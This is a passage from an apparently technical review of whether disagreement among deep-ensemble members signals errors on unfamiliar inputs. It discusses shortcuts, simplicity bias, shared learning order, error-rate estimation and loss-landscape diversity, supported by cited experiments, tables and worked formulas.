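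This is true of trained networks but does not follow from the formula, since members with low uncertainty of their own can still disagree strongly, as in the 0.9/0.1 example. Abe and colleagues also show that exact Bayesian inference does give more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs after a similar adjustment, and they therefore advise caution in treating an ensemble's disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. However, their control does not address premise 3, because they do not test whether disagreement separates right answers from wrong ones among images with equal member uncertainty.

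### Whether a larger network does the same job

If disagreement adds so little, a single better network might offer the same protection. Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling the number of filters in a network's layers did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium and heavy distortion. Abe and colleagues instead looked for a larger network that matched an ensemble's performance. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and a single WideResNet-18-4, a wider network of related design, had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1.

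Abe and colleagues then measured how much the ensemble and the larger network each improved on a single ResNet-18, image by image. These improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on shifted ones, so the two mostly helped with the same images. By the ambiguity decomposition, the members' disagreement on an image equals the ensemble's improvement over its average member. They conclude that disagreement indicates how much a larger network would improve the prediction.

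They also plotted accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on familiar data for 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. The single networks fell close to a line, and the ensembles fell on the same line. An ensemble was more accurate on shifted data than its members, but no more accurate than a single network that matched it on familiar data. This was also true of ensembles that mixed architectures.

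Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, reply that ensembling and enlarging a network improve predictions in different ways. They trained 3,000 networks: 100 for each combination of two architecture families, five widths and three image datasets. For each network, they recorded the probability it gave to the correct label of every test image. Networks trained by the same recipe gave different probabilities to the same image, but the distribution of probabilities across the test images was almost the same for each network. Wang and Wang call this distributional equivalence.

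Distributional equivalence explains why an ensemble can beat all its members. The guarantee that an ensemble does at least as well as its average member would be of little use if one member were much better than the rest. Under distributional equivalence, every member has the same loss, so an ensemble that beats the average beats each member. The convexity inequality that Wang and Wang call insufficient on its own is still part of the explanation.

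Their account of ensemble size starts from idealized members that give the correct label a probability of either 1 or 0. Let s(x) be the share of all possible members that are right on input x. The expected squared error of M members on the correct label's probability is

$$E_x\big[(1-s(x))^2\big]+\frac{1}{M}E_x\big[s(x)(1-s(x))\big].$$

Adding members shrinks only the second term, so the loss approaches a limit set by the training recipe. Enlarging the network changes s(x) and therefore changes that limit. This difference in mechanism is compatible with the result of Abe and colleagues, because the two methods can still help with the same images. The main experiments of Wang and Wang use no shifted data, so they don't test the finding about disagreement on unfamiliar inputs.

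The formula also bears on premise 3. s(1 − s) measures how far members differ in whether they are right. It equals 0.09 when 90% of members are right and also when only 10% are, and it falls to zero as the share of wrong members rises from half to all. It is therefore lowest on the easiest inputs and on blind spots, although it doesn't count differences in which wrong label members choose.

### Detecting images of unknown kinds

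The shifted images in the study by Abe and colleagues all had a correct label that the networks could have given, but some inputs that networks encounter in practice do not. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes. They then tested how well an uncertainty score could distinguish images in those classes from nine collections of images outside them, including textures, medical images and random noise.

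The table compares one network's entropy with the three terms in the decomposition of the ensemble's entropy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. The false-positive rates are measured at the threshold where the true-positive rate is 95%, and lower is better. The last column is for iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs.

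| Score | Mean AUROC | Mean false-positive rate | False-positive rate, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network's entropy | 86.0% | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| Ensemble, total | 88.2% | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Ensemble, average member uncertainty | 88.1% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 83.5% | 78.8% | 90.1% |

The ensemble beat a single network at detecting unfamiliar images, but its disagreement alone did worse than a single network. On iNaturalist, leaving disagreement out of the total uncertainty improved detection. Xia and Bouganis's explanation is that members can disagree strongly only if they are individually confident. On many unfamiliar images every member is unsure, so their predictions all move towards an even spread over the labels and disagreement stays low. These images could already be detected from the members' own uncertainty. At a given level of average member uncertainty,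 disagreement was again much the same on familiar and unfamiliar images, except for a slight increase on textures.

Xia and Bouganis argue that the ensemble helps because each member can detect unfamiliar images by itself, and different members misjudge different images. Averaging their scores cancels some of those mistakes. If so, averaging a better score should work better still, and it did. The energy score, which uses the network's raw outputs before they are turned into probabilities, gave a mean AUROC of 88.6% for one network and 90.2% when averaged over five.

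Disagreement was the best of the entropy-based scores on one collection, ImageNet-O, which contains images chosen because a trained ResNet labels them confidently although none of the labels fits. Here the members were probably confident enough to contradict one another, as premise 2 requires. But results on ImageNet-O may overstate how well disagreement works, because images chosen to fool one network need not fool separately trained networks in the same way, whereas a shared blind spot would.

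### When errors grow faster than disagreement

When the members of a regression ensemble each predict a single number without a variance, their disagreement is the ensemble's only uncertainty signal. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* tested such an ensemble, made of five networks trained to predict air pressure and friction over the surface of fastbacks, which are cars with a sloping rear. The test set had 100 fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, whose rear is similar, and 100 estate cars, whose rear is much blunter.

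Average disagreement barely distinguished notchbacks from fastbacks, with an AUROC of 0.56. It distinguished estate cars well, at 0.88, and better than the two rival methods in the study. But it understated how much worse the predictions became on estate cars, where the typical pressure error was 35% larger than on fastbacks and disagreement was only 11% larger. Multiplying disagreement by a fixed factor can correct a constant error in scale, but it would not remove this mismatch because the same factor applies to both kinds of car.

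Vieira and colleagues found weaker disagreement among graph neural networks. These networks process data in which items are linked, such as road networks and molecules, and each layer updates an item's representation using those of its neighbours. They trained ensembles of five networks on eight datasets and measured how much more probability the ensembles assigned to the correct answers than a single network did. The gain was below 1% in classification and typically about 5% in regression, with a maximum of about 14%. Gains on established image benchmarks are about 20%.

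Most of the gain did not come from better uncertainty estimates. In regression, Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's average prediction but gave it the variance of one randomly chosen member, which discards the disagreement term. On two of three datasets, this did almost as well as the full ensemble. On every task, disagreement between members was much smaller than their average uncertainty. Vieira and colleagues use the term epistemic collapse for separately trained members arriving at nearly the same predictions. The members' weights still differed, since averaging them generally gave a worse network than any single member.

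The failure was clearest on a dataset of traffic speeds, where the neural networks had to predict speeds at unmeasured points on roads. The table reports negative log-likelihood, which penalizes both large errors and misplaced confidence, so lower is better. The constant baseline predicts the same bell curve everywhere, with the mean and variance of the training speeds.

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Root-mean-square error |
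|---|---|---|
| Constant baseline | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| Single graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian graph network | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the baseline but was so overconfident that its likelihood was much worse. Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at points with known speeds. The Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes nearby points have similar values, became less certain farther from the measurements. Better uncertainty estimates were therefore possible on this task, but the ensemble's members did not differ enough to produce them.

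Vieira and colleagues also tested ensembles under distribution shift on two datasets, training on sparsely interlinked neighbourhoods and testing on densely interlinked ones. Accuracy dropped sharply. On one dataset, the share of variance that the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36. Even so, the ensemble improved likelihood over a single network by less than 3% on that dataset and less than 1% on the other. The members made many more errors on the shifted data but did not disagree enough to reflect them.

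### How smoothing limits disagreement

Vieira and colleagues attribute the collapse to the way these networks mix information between neighbouring nodes, which makes predictions change gradually across the graph. At nodes with training labels, each member's predictions deviate little from the ensemble mean, because every member fits the labels. If this deviation also changes little between neighbouring nodes, it can't become large unless some nodes are poorly connected to the labelled ones.

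Their theorem turns this into a limit. The energy of a set of predictions z is the sum of squared differences across all links,

$$\mathcal{E}(z)=\sum_{\{i,j\}\ \text{linked}}(z_i-z_j)^2,$$

so smooth predictions have low energy. Let ρ be an upper limit on the members' expected energy, and let $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ be the least energy with which any predictions can fit the training labels. If the members fit those labels exactly, their total disagreement V, summed over all nodes, satisfies

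$$V\le\frac{\rho-\mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

The number λ depends on the graph and is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the labelled ones. The numerator is the energy left for disagreement after the members fit the labels.

The smallest case is a chain of three nodes whose ends have labels 0 and 2. If a member predicts z for the middle node, the energy is $z^2+(2-z)^2$, which has a minimum of 2 at z = 1. Since λ is also 2 here, if the members' expected energy is at most 4, the variance of their predictions for the middle node is at most (4 − 2)/2 = 1. With nine unlabelled nodes between the labelled ends, λ falls to about 0.1, and the same expected energy above the minimum allows about twenty times as much total disagreement.

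This bound does not depend on the true values at the unlabelled nodes. If the true value at the middle node were 10, the limit on disagreement would still be 1, and all the members would be far off. Smoothness is a good assumption when neighbours are alike, but when they are not, it can give every member the same error and keep their disagreement low.

The theorem assumes that ρ is small. Earlier theory shows that smoothing can reduce the energy as layers are added, but the energy also depends on the trained weights. The bound covers predictions for individual nodes, so it does not explain the results for whole molecules. Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that it also cannot explain by itself why the Bayesian network did better than the ensemble on the traffic data. The theorem is consistent with the largest gain, which came on a dataset where linked items often have different values and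 accurate networks therefore can't be as smooth.

### Disagreement as an estimate of the error rate

Disagreement has been better at estimating how often a network is wrong overall. Error rates alone set only an upper limit on how often two networks disagree, but in experiments the disagreement rate has tended to be close to the error rate itself. Nakkiran and Bansal reported this in 2020 for networks trained on separate datasets. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found nearly the same for networks trained on the same data with different random seeds, so an engineer can estimate accuracy on new inputs without labels for them.

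In one set of tests, networks were trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Pairs that differed only in initialization had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of test images. Pairs that differed only in data order had an error rate of 33.5% and disagreed on 30.2%. When both the initialization and the training images differed, the error rate was 33.6% and the disagreement rate was 34.8%. Sharing training images therefore caused the disagreement rate to slightly underestimate the error rate.

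Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates are equal on average if the ensemble's votes are calibrated. This means that among inputs for which a share q of all possible training runs would choose a label, that label is correct for a share q. With two labels the proof is short. Take the inputs on which a share q of runs choose label A. Two random runs disagree on such an input with probability 2q(1 − q). By calibration, A is correct for a share q of these inputs, where a run errs with probability 1 − q. B is correct for the rest, where a run errs with probability q. The average error rate is

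$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q),$$

which equals the disagreement rate.

This equality holds for groups of inputs but can fail for every input in a group. If q = 0.8, two runs disagree with probability 0.32 on each input in the group, but a run errs with probability 0.2 on inputs where A is correct and 0.8 on inputs where B is correct. Disagreement therefore correctly estimates the group's error rate but can't be used to identify the inputs where errors are more likely.

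The equality also implies that members share many of their errors. Let two members each have error rate ε, and let their joint error rate be $p_{12}$ and their wrong agreement w. They disagree when exactly one is wrong or when both are wrong with different labels, so the disagreement rate is

$$2(\varepsilon-p_{12})+(p_{12}-w)=2\varepsilon-p_{12}-w.$$

If the disagreement rate equals ε, then $p_{12}+w=\varepsilon$. Since w can't exceed $p_{12}$, the joint error rate must be at least ε/2. Two members that are each wrong 10% of the time are then wrong together on at least 5% of inputs, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. So if the disagreement rate accurately estimates the error rate, that is evidence against the independence that made premise 3 look plausible.

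Calibration also rules out unanimous errors, because q is 1 when every run chooses the same label, and that label must then always be correct. Suppose the error and disagreement rates are both 10% on familiar inputs. At a new site, all runs give the same wrong label on 5% of inputs, and the rates on the rest are unchanged. The overall error rate rises to 14.5%, while the disagreement rate falls to 9.5%.

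Jiang and colleagues tested whether calibration holds under distribution shift using PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained networks on one style and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly matched error except from photographs to cartoons, from photographs to sketches, and from sketches to photographs. An engineer can't tell in advance whether disagreement will match error, because checking calibration requires labelled data from the new setting, which the method was meant to make unnecessary. Kirsch and Gal objected in 2022 that the calibration condition weakens under distribution shift, when an estimate without labels would be most useful. Ovadia and colleagues' finding that calibration worsens as images become more distorted supports this objection.

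*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) gives a way to estimate accuracy on shifted data without assuming that disagreement equals error. It builds on the pattern that Abe and colleagues used, in which accuracy on shifted data is a linear function of accuracy on familiar data across many networks. When this pattern holds, the rate at which pairs of networks agree on shifted data also tends to be a linear function of their agreement on familiar data, with nearly the same slope and intercept. An engineer can find the agreement line without labels and use it to predict accuracy. Suppose that pairs with 90% agreement on familiar data have 70% agreement on shifted data, and that pairs with 95% agreement on familiar data have 80%. The line through these points has a slope of 2, so a network with 93% accuracy on familiar data should have about 76% accuracy on shifted data.

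The method estimated accuracy without labels better than earlier methods did across a wide range of networks and datasets. Its developers do not claim that the pattern always holds, but they suggest checking whether the agreement rates fall on a line as a partial test. The method predicts a single accuracy figure for a network on a whole dataset. A hospital could use it to estimate that a diagnostic network will be wrong on about 24% of its patients. That may be reason enough not to use the network, but a deference rule has to identify which patients those are.

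## Why separately trained networks learn the same wrong rule

Ensemble members that differ only in their random seeds share their data, loss, architecture and training algorithm. More than one rule often fits the training data, and this shared setup may lead all the members to learn the same one. If that rule gives wrong answers on some kind of unfamiliar input, the members are wrong together and premise 3 fails.

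### A misleading feature in the training data

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. For example, a network trained on photographs of cows may learn to recognize grass instead of cows. The same shortcuts are available to every ensemble member trained on the same data.

In *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) built a shortcut whose difficulty can be adjusted. The training images show black silhouettes of MNIST digits on photographic backgrounds. Each digit has its own N backgrounds, so a network can identify the digit from the background alone. The shortcut is easier when N is smaller, because there are fewer backgrounds to memorize. In the main test, the same backgrounds appear behind the wrong digits. The silhouettes were readable, since a network trained on them without backgrounds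 reached about 94% accuracy.

The table gives accuracy on the misleading backgrounds for a small convolutional network and for ensembles of eight such networks.

| Backgrounds per digit | Training loss | One network | Ensemble of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Squared error | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | Squared error | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| 8 | Cross-entropy | 38.2% | 37.3% |

With the fewest backgrounds, both single networks and ensembles named the background's digit on nearly every image. If each of eight members does this on 99% of images, all eight do it on the same images at least 92% of the time, so they share a blind spot. The ensemble helped most at N = 8 with squared error, where a single network followed the background on 26.9% of images and the ensemble on 16.3%. The members must therefore have followed it on partly different images. With cross-entropy, the ensemble did not help at N =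 8.

Two larger architectures did worse at N = 8, scoring 13.0% and 26.6%, probably because they can memorize more backgrounds. Hidayat excluded runs of these architectures that failed to fit the familiar data, so the comparison is less certain.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured simplicity by counting the cuts needed to separate two classes along a single feature. One cut is enough if every positive example has a higher value than every negative one. If the classes alternate in five bands, separating them takes four cuts.

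One of their datasets had one single-cut feature and 49 five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by shuffling a feature's values among the examples, which removes its connection to the label. Shuffling the single-cut feature reduced the network's score from a perfect 1.0 to 0.5, no better than guessing, while shuffling all the other features together left it at 1.0. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all gave this result. When the single-cut feature was missing, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the five-band features.

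The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above photographs of cars and a handwritten 1 above photographs of trucks. Four standard image architectures classified the combined images from the digit alone, although one could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only photographs. All four would therefore label a 0 above a truck as a car.

Networks used only the simpler, single-cut feature even when it was right just 95% of the time and the others were always right, and they reached about 95% accuracy.

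Shah and colleagues also tested ensembles, in two settings where a single network reached about 75% accuracy. In the first, all the features were equally simple. Networks trained from different seeds used different features, and ensembling improved accuracy by roughly 15% with five networks and 20% with ten. In the second, one simple feature was right 75% of the time and many complex features were always right. Every network used the simple feature, and ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75% because their members failed on the same examples. Changing the random seed can therefore change which of several equally simple features a network uses, but in these experiments it did not lead any network to use a more complex feature instead of a simple one.

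Changing the scale of the random starting weights, from a tenth to ten times the usual value, did not affect reliance on the simple feature. That reliance weakened when training started from a network that had already learned the complex features, but an ordinary random seed does not produce such a network.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a result of this kind for two-layer networks. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match. The third value is a shortcut that equals the label except in a small share λ of training examples. Training uses roughly as many examples as a network would need to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut. With probability at least $1-d^{-C}$, for a constant C, the trained network then has

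$$\text{accuracy}\ge 1-d^{-C}\ \text{where the shortcut is right},\qquad \text{accuracy}\le d^{-C}\ \text{where it is wrong}.$$

The probability covers both the random initialization and the random choice of examples, so the theorem also applies to an ensemble. For five members, it holds for all of them with probability at least $1-5d^{-C}$. When it does, they give the same wrong label on all but a fraction $5d^{-C}$ of the inputs where the shortcut misleads. The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as d grows. When λ is constant, early evidence suggests that a network eventually also learns the true rule while retaining the shortcut.

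More data can therefore help if they contain enough exceptions to the shortcut. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, estimate how much data it takes by treating learning as compression. A rule costs L bits to describe, plus an average of D extra bits per example for its imperfect predictions. The total for N examples is L + ND. A complex rule becomes cheaper than a shortcut when

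$$N>\frac{L_{\text{complex}}-L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}}-D_{\text{complex}}}.$$

If the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut and saves 0.05 bits per example, the switch comes at 20,000 examples. If the shortcut predicts the training labels equally well, the saving is zero and no amount of such data produces a switch. In tests on coloured digits, networks switched features in the order this account predicts. It also predicts that very large datasets can do harm by making it worthwhile to learn complicated details that hold only in the training environment.

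### A shared order of learning

Networks also tend to learn examples in the same order. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, trained 27 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from different random starts and recorded which images each network classified correctly after every pass through the data. At almost every stage, nearly all the networks were right on an image or nearly all were wrong. If they had learned independently, some networks would have been right and others wrong on most images.

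Hacohen and colleagues compared learning orders by scoring each image on how early a group of networks learned it, then correlating the scores from different groups.

| Groups compared | Data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 and other ResNet-50 networks | ImageNet | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 and DenseNet | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| ResNet-50 and AlexNet | ImageNet | 0.87 |
| Small convolutional networks and AdaBoost on pixels | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 |
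| Small convolutional networks and AdaBoost on features from a trained network | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 |

AdaBoost, a different learning method that adds up the outputs of many simple classifiers, showed low correlations. This suggests that the order depends on how neural networks learn as well as on the data. The order hardly changed when groups of networks were trained on separate random portions of a dataset.

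Members that learn examples in the same order make the same errors, because if they stop at the same accuracy, they leave the same examples unlearned. Suppose that every member learns images in exactly the same order and is right on 76% of them. Any two members are then both wrong on 24% of images, compared with 5.8% if their errors were independent. This is an extreme case of the uneven difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's argument. Hacohen and colleagues also found that networks usually gave the same label when they were wrong, and such errors cannot be detected by checking whether members disagree.

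The 27 networks also labeled images from outside ImageNet. They agreed less on random noise than on photographs of indoor scenes, in line with premise 2, but even on noise they agreed more than if they had chosen labels at random.

Networks learned examples in different orders when the labels were random, when the data were two overlapping clouds of points, and when the images were artificial striped patterns. Hacohen and colleagues found no natural dataset where this happened. They do not explain what makes an example easy.

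Research on language models has found similar regularities. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed a model's loss on individual tokens, the short pieces of text it predicts. The loss on a token typically stays flat, drops sharply and then levels off. In their examples from three runs with different seeds, a given token's loss drops at nearly the same point in training. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared which subject areas contribute most and least at each stage of training. The pattern was highly consistent between runs that differed only in their starting weights, and perhaps slightly less so between runs that differed in data order. Both studies concern what models learn and when, so they are only indirect evidence about shared errors.

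### The assumptions of an architecture

An architecture makes some rules easier to learn than others, and ensemble members with the same architecture share this bias. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this with strings of parentheses. The training data fit both a counting rule, which requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and a nesting rule, which also requires them to pair up properly. The data contained no strings like "())(()", which satisfies the counting rule but breaks the nesting rule.

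Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with different depths, widths, seeds and weight decay, a training setting that pulls weights towards zero. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. No one-layer network learned the nesting rule. All the one-layer networks trained with weight decay learned the counting rule, so an ensemble of them would unanimously accept "())(()". If nesting is the intended rule, accuracy on familiar strings would not reveal this error.

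Even with the same architecture, networks with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the seed and the settings. Ensemble members that learned different rules would disagree on exactly the strings where the rules conflict, as premise 2 predicts.

In *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019) trained small networks on two-dimensional datasets with large empty regions. Two classifiers could agree on every training point and disagree everywhere in these gaps, but networks trained from different random starts drew essentially identical boundaries through them. On five real datasets, the researchers then trained networks on the half of the examples nearest the centre of the data and tested them on the outer half. The average correlation between ensemble members' errors was 0.9 on one dataset and 1.0, after rounding, on the other four.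 It was also between 0.9 and 1.0 on ordinary random splits, so moving to unfamiliar inputs did not make the errors noticeably more independent.

### A worked example with two features

A linear model with two weights is small enough to show the whole process. Each training input is (3s, s) with label s, where s is +1 or −1. The model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and it fits every training example exactly when

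$$3w_1+w_2=1.$$

Many pairs of weights satisfy this equation. Suppose the true label always follows the second feature, so the correct weights are (0, 1). These weights fit the training data, but so do (1/3, 0), which use only the first feature.

Starting from zero weights, gradient descent on the squared error reaches only one of these solutions. For every training example, the gradient with respect to the weights is a multiple of (3, 1), so each step moves the weights along that direction. The first weight changes three times as fast as the second because the first feature is three times as large. The weights therefore stay on the line c(3, 1) and stop when 10c = 1, at (0.3, 0.1).

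Members actually start from random weights. Let each starting weight be an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation α. Training never changes the part of the start that is perpendicular to (3, 1), because the training data cannot see it. A trained member therefore has weights

$$w=(0.3,\,0.1)+z\,\frac{(1,-3)}{\sqrt{10}},$$

where z is the unchanged part of the start, with standard deviation α.

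Now give the members the input (3, −1), on which the two features conflict. The true label is −1, and a member predicts

$$3(0.3)-0.1+z\,\frac{6}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 0.8+1.9z.$$

The predictions have mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1.9α. At α = 0.1 the standard deviation is 0.19, so a prediction has the right sign only if it falls more than four standard deviations below the mean, which happens for about one member in 80,000.

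| Scale of starting weights α | Standard deviation of predictions | Members with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 99.999% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 80% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 66% |

Premises 1 and 2 both hold here. The members agree exactly on the training inputs and differ on the new one. At α = 0.1, however, they all predict a value above zero and differ only in its size. A deference rule with a threshold below 0.19 would still defer on this input, and the threshold could be that low because the members don't disagree on the training inputs. In a real ensemble, noise and incomplete training cause some disagreement on familiar inputs, which limits how low the threshold can be set.

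Raising α increases disagreement without adding information about which feature matters. If the true label followed the first feature, the members would be right about (3, −1) but would disagree just as much. Deep networks also do not always behave like the linear model. Shah and colleagues found that larger starting weights did not change which feature their networks used.

### Missing and misleading shortcuts

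Shortcuts can also increase disagreement. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) trained ensembles of three networks to sort the digits 1 to 9 into three groups. In some training sets, a colour covering the whole image also indicated the group. They then tested the ensembles on uncoloured images of 0, a digit the networks had never seen.

Without a shortcut in training, disagreement on the zeros varied widely and was seldom extreme. When colour revealed the group in at least 95% of training images, the members confidently chose different groups and disagreement neared its maximum. These results cover only the 20% of predictions with the least confidence, so they probably overstate typical disagreement. A weaker shortcut, a single coloured pixel, had a smaller effect. When that pixel was present in every training image, the members eventually began to agree again.

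The two-feature model suggests why these results differ from Hidayat's. The uncoloured zeros lacked the shortcut, whereas Hidayat's shuffled backgrounds contained one that pointed to the wrong answer. For the input (0, 1), which lacks the first feature, members' predictions at α = 0.1 have mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.095, so about 15% of members predict the wrong sign. Small differences between members can change their answers when the shortcut is missing, but a misleading shortcut, as in (3, −1), is strong enough to outweigh those differences.

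Hidayat's second test fits this explanation. With four backgrounds per digit, an ensemble of eight raised accuracy from 45.7% to 67.6% on new backgrounds, but only from 37.5% to 42.1% on shuffled ones. New backgrounds are unfamiliar in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, an engineer who tests a deference rule only on inputs without the shortcut may overestimate how well it works when the shortcut misleads.

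### Uncertainty that more training data cannot remove

In the two-feature example, a million more inputs of the form (3s, s) would not settle the choice between the features. Likewise, more training data in Young's example would not reveal the hidden coin toss that sets the B labels, because the training data are all of kind A. In a noisy version where each B label matches the coin with probability 0.9, not knowing the coin adds 0.368 nats (units of entropy using natural logarithms) to the uncertainty about a B label, however many A examples there are.

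The result also holds when B inputs are rare in training. If one in 10,000 training examples is of kind B, at least a quarter of this uncertainty remains until the training set has about 7,800 examples.

Young proves two theorems about what ensemble disagreement measures in such cases. In the first, disagreement vanishes while the uncertainty remains. The members learn from many separate training sets, each with its own coin toss, and from the correct answers to B questions about them. Since the A data never reveal the coin, the best prediction is always 50/50. The theorem has three assumptions:

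- The members can represent the best possible prediction, and no other prediction has an equally low expected loss.
- With enough training, members come arbitrarily close to that prediction from almost any seed.
- The disagreement measure is bounded and continuous, and is zero when all predictions are identical.

All members then converge on 50/50 and their disagreement falls to zero. In Young's experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 nats as the training budget grew, while the true value stayed at 0.368. This failure is milder than a confident shared error because the averaged prediction is still 50/50, so a rule based on total uncertainty would defer. However, the entropy split would attribute all the uncertainty to noise.

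The second theorem generalizes the two-feature example. It assumes a linear model with more weights than training examples, labels without noise, and gradient descent in very small steps on the squared error until the model fits exactly. The starting weights are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation α. For a new input x, the variance of the members' predictions is

$$\alpha^2\lVert P_Nx\rVert^2.$$

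Here $P_Nx$ is the part of x that is perpendicular to every training input. For the input (3, −1) its length is 1.9, which gives the standard deviation of 1.9α found above. In Young's experiments with 60 weights and 20 examples, this formula predicted the measured variance with a median error of 1.9%.

The formula partly supports premise 2, because disagreement is zero on combinations of the training inputs and grows as x moves away from them. But the scale of the disagreement depends on α, a training setting. Suppose that, before we see any data, the true weights are equally likely to be positive or negative, with a typical size of τ. The correct variance is then $\tau^2\lVert P_Nx\rVert^2$, which disagreement matches only if α equals τ. With α = 0.1 and τ = 1, disagreement understates the variance by a factor of 100.

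Practical deep ensembles meet neither set of assumptions exactly, and Young places them between the two cases. The first theorem best fits models trained on many datasets to make predictions about new ones. A conventional ensemble trains on a single dataset that many networks could fit, which is closer to the second theorem, but deep networks are not linear, labels contain noise, and training often stops early. Weight decay would move the linear model towards the first case, because it shrinks the part of the starting weights that does not affect predictions on the training data, and fitting the data does not restore it.

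Ruling out the wrong rule requires a different kind of data, not just more of the same. Adding the example (3, −1) with label −1 to the two-feature training set requires $3w_1-w_2=-1$ as well as $3w_1+w_2=1$. The only solution is $(w_1, w_2) = (0, 1)$, so every member learns the correct rule regardless of its starting weights.

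## What the loss landscape explains about diversity

In the two-feature example, every pair of weights with $3w_1+w_2=1$ fits the training data, and a member's random start determines where on that line it ends up. A deep network also has many weight settings that fit its data, but they form a much more complicated shape. The loss landscape represents each setting of the weights as a location and the loss there as a height. Training moves a network downhill. A mode is a solution at the bottom of a low region, and a basin is a region of weight space in which a straight line between any two solutions stays at low loss.

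A common explanation for the diversity of deep ensembles is that their members end up in different basins of the loss landscape. Good evidence supports this on ordinary test data, but a network's position in the landscape does not reliably predict whether it fails on the same kinds of inputs as other members.

### Different starts and different functions

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) asked why random seeds alone are enough to make a good ensemble. They proposed that networks trained from different starts reach different modes, meaning different functions from inputs to predictions. Many Bayesian methods instead sample weight settings around one trained network. Under this hypothesis, those samples stay in a single mode and make similar predictions.

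They first compared networks trained on CIFAR-10, measuring how closely two networks' weights point in the same direction and how often the networks choose different labels. Snapshots from a single training run were similar in both respects. Runs from different starts ended with nearly perpendicular weights and disagreed much more often. The disagreement supports the hypothesis, but the perpendicular weights are only weak evidence for it, since two random lists of millions of numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular.

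Fort and colleagues then sampled around a trained solution in four ways. They moved its weights in random directions, applied dropout, and drew new weights from two kinds of Gaussian distribution fitted to the network's weights from late in training. Some samples were far from the original solution in weight space, but their predictions were similar to the original's.

To adjust for accuracy, the researchers divided the share d of inputs on which a sampled network and the reference disagree by the sampled network's error rate, 1 − a, and plotted the result against accuracy. They call this plot the diversity–accuracy plane. It has two idealized limits. If the reference has accuracy $a^*$, there are C labels and the two networks err independently, then

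$$d=a^*(1-a)+a(1-a^*)+(1-a)(1-a^*)\frac{C-2}{C-1}.$$

Two networks with 90% accuracy on ten labels would then disagree on 18.9% of inputs, a score of 1.89. The lower limit describes a network that copies the reference but changes some labels at random:

$$d=\frac{(C-1)(a^*-a)}{Ca^*-1}.$$

Lowering accuracy from 90% to 80% this way changes 11.25% of the labels, which gives a score of 0.56. At equal accuracy, the score is zero.

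Independently trained networks had a better combination of accuracy and diversity than any of the four sampling methods. The same held on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the gap was larger for harder tasks and stronger networks. Independent training still fell short of the upper limit.

The tests by Jiang and colleagues show how large that shortfall can be when networks are different functions but still share many of their errors. Pairs that differed only in initialization scored 0.91, compared with an upper limit of 1.63 at the same accuracy.

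Fort and colleagues also tested CIFAR-10-trained networks on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. They measured how far the predictions of five networks diverged from their average prediction, a measure similar to the disagreement term in the entropy split.

| Source of the networks | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
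| Snapshots of one run | 0.153 |
| Bell curve over the main directions of variation | 0.087 |
| Separate bell curve for each weight | 0.034 |

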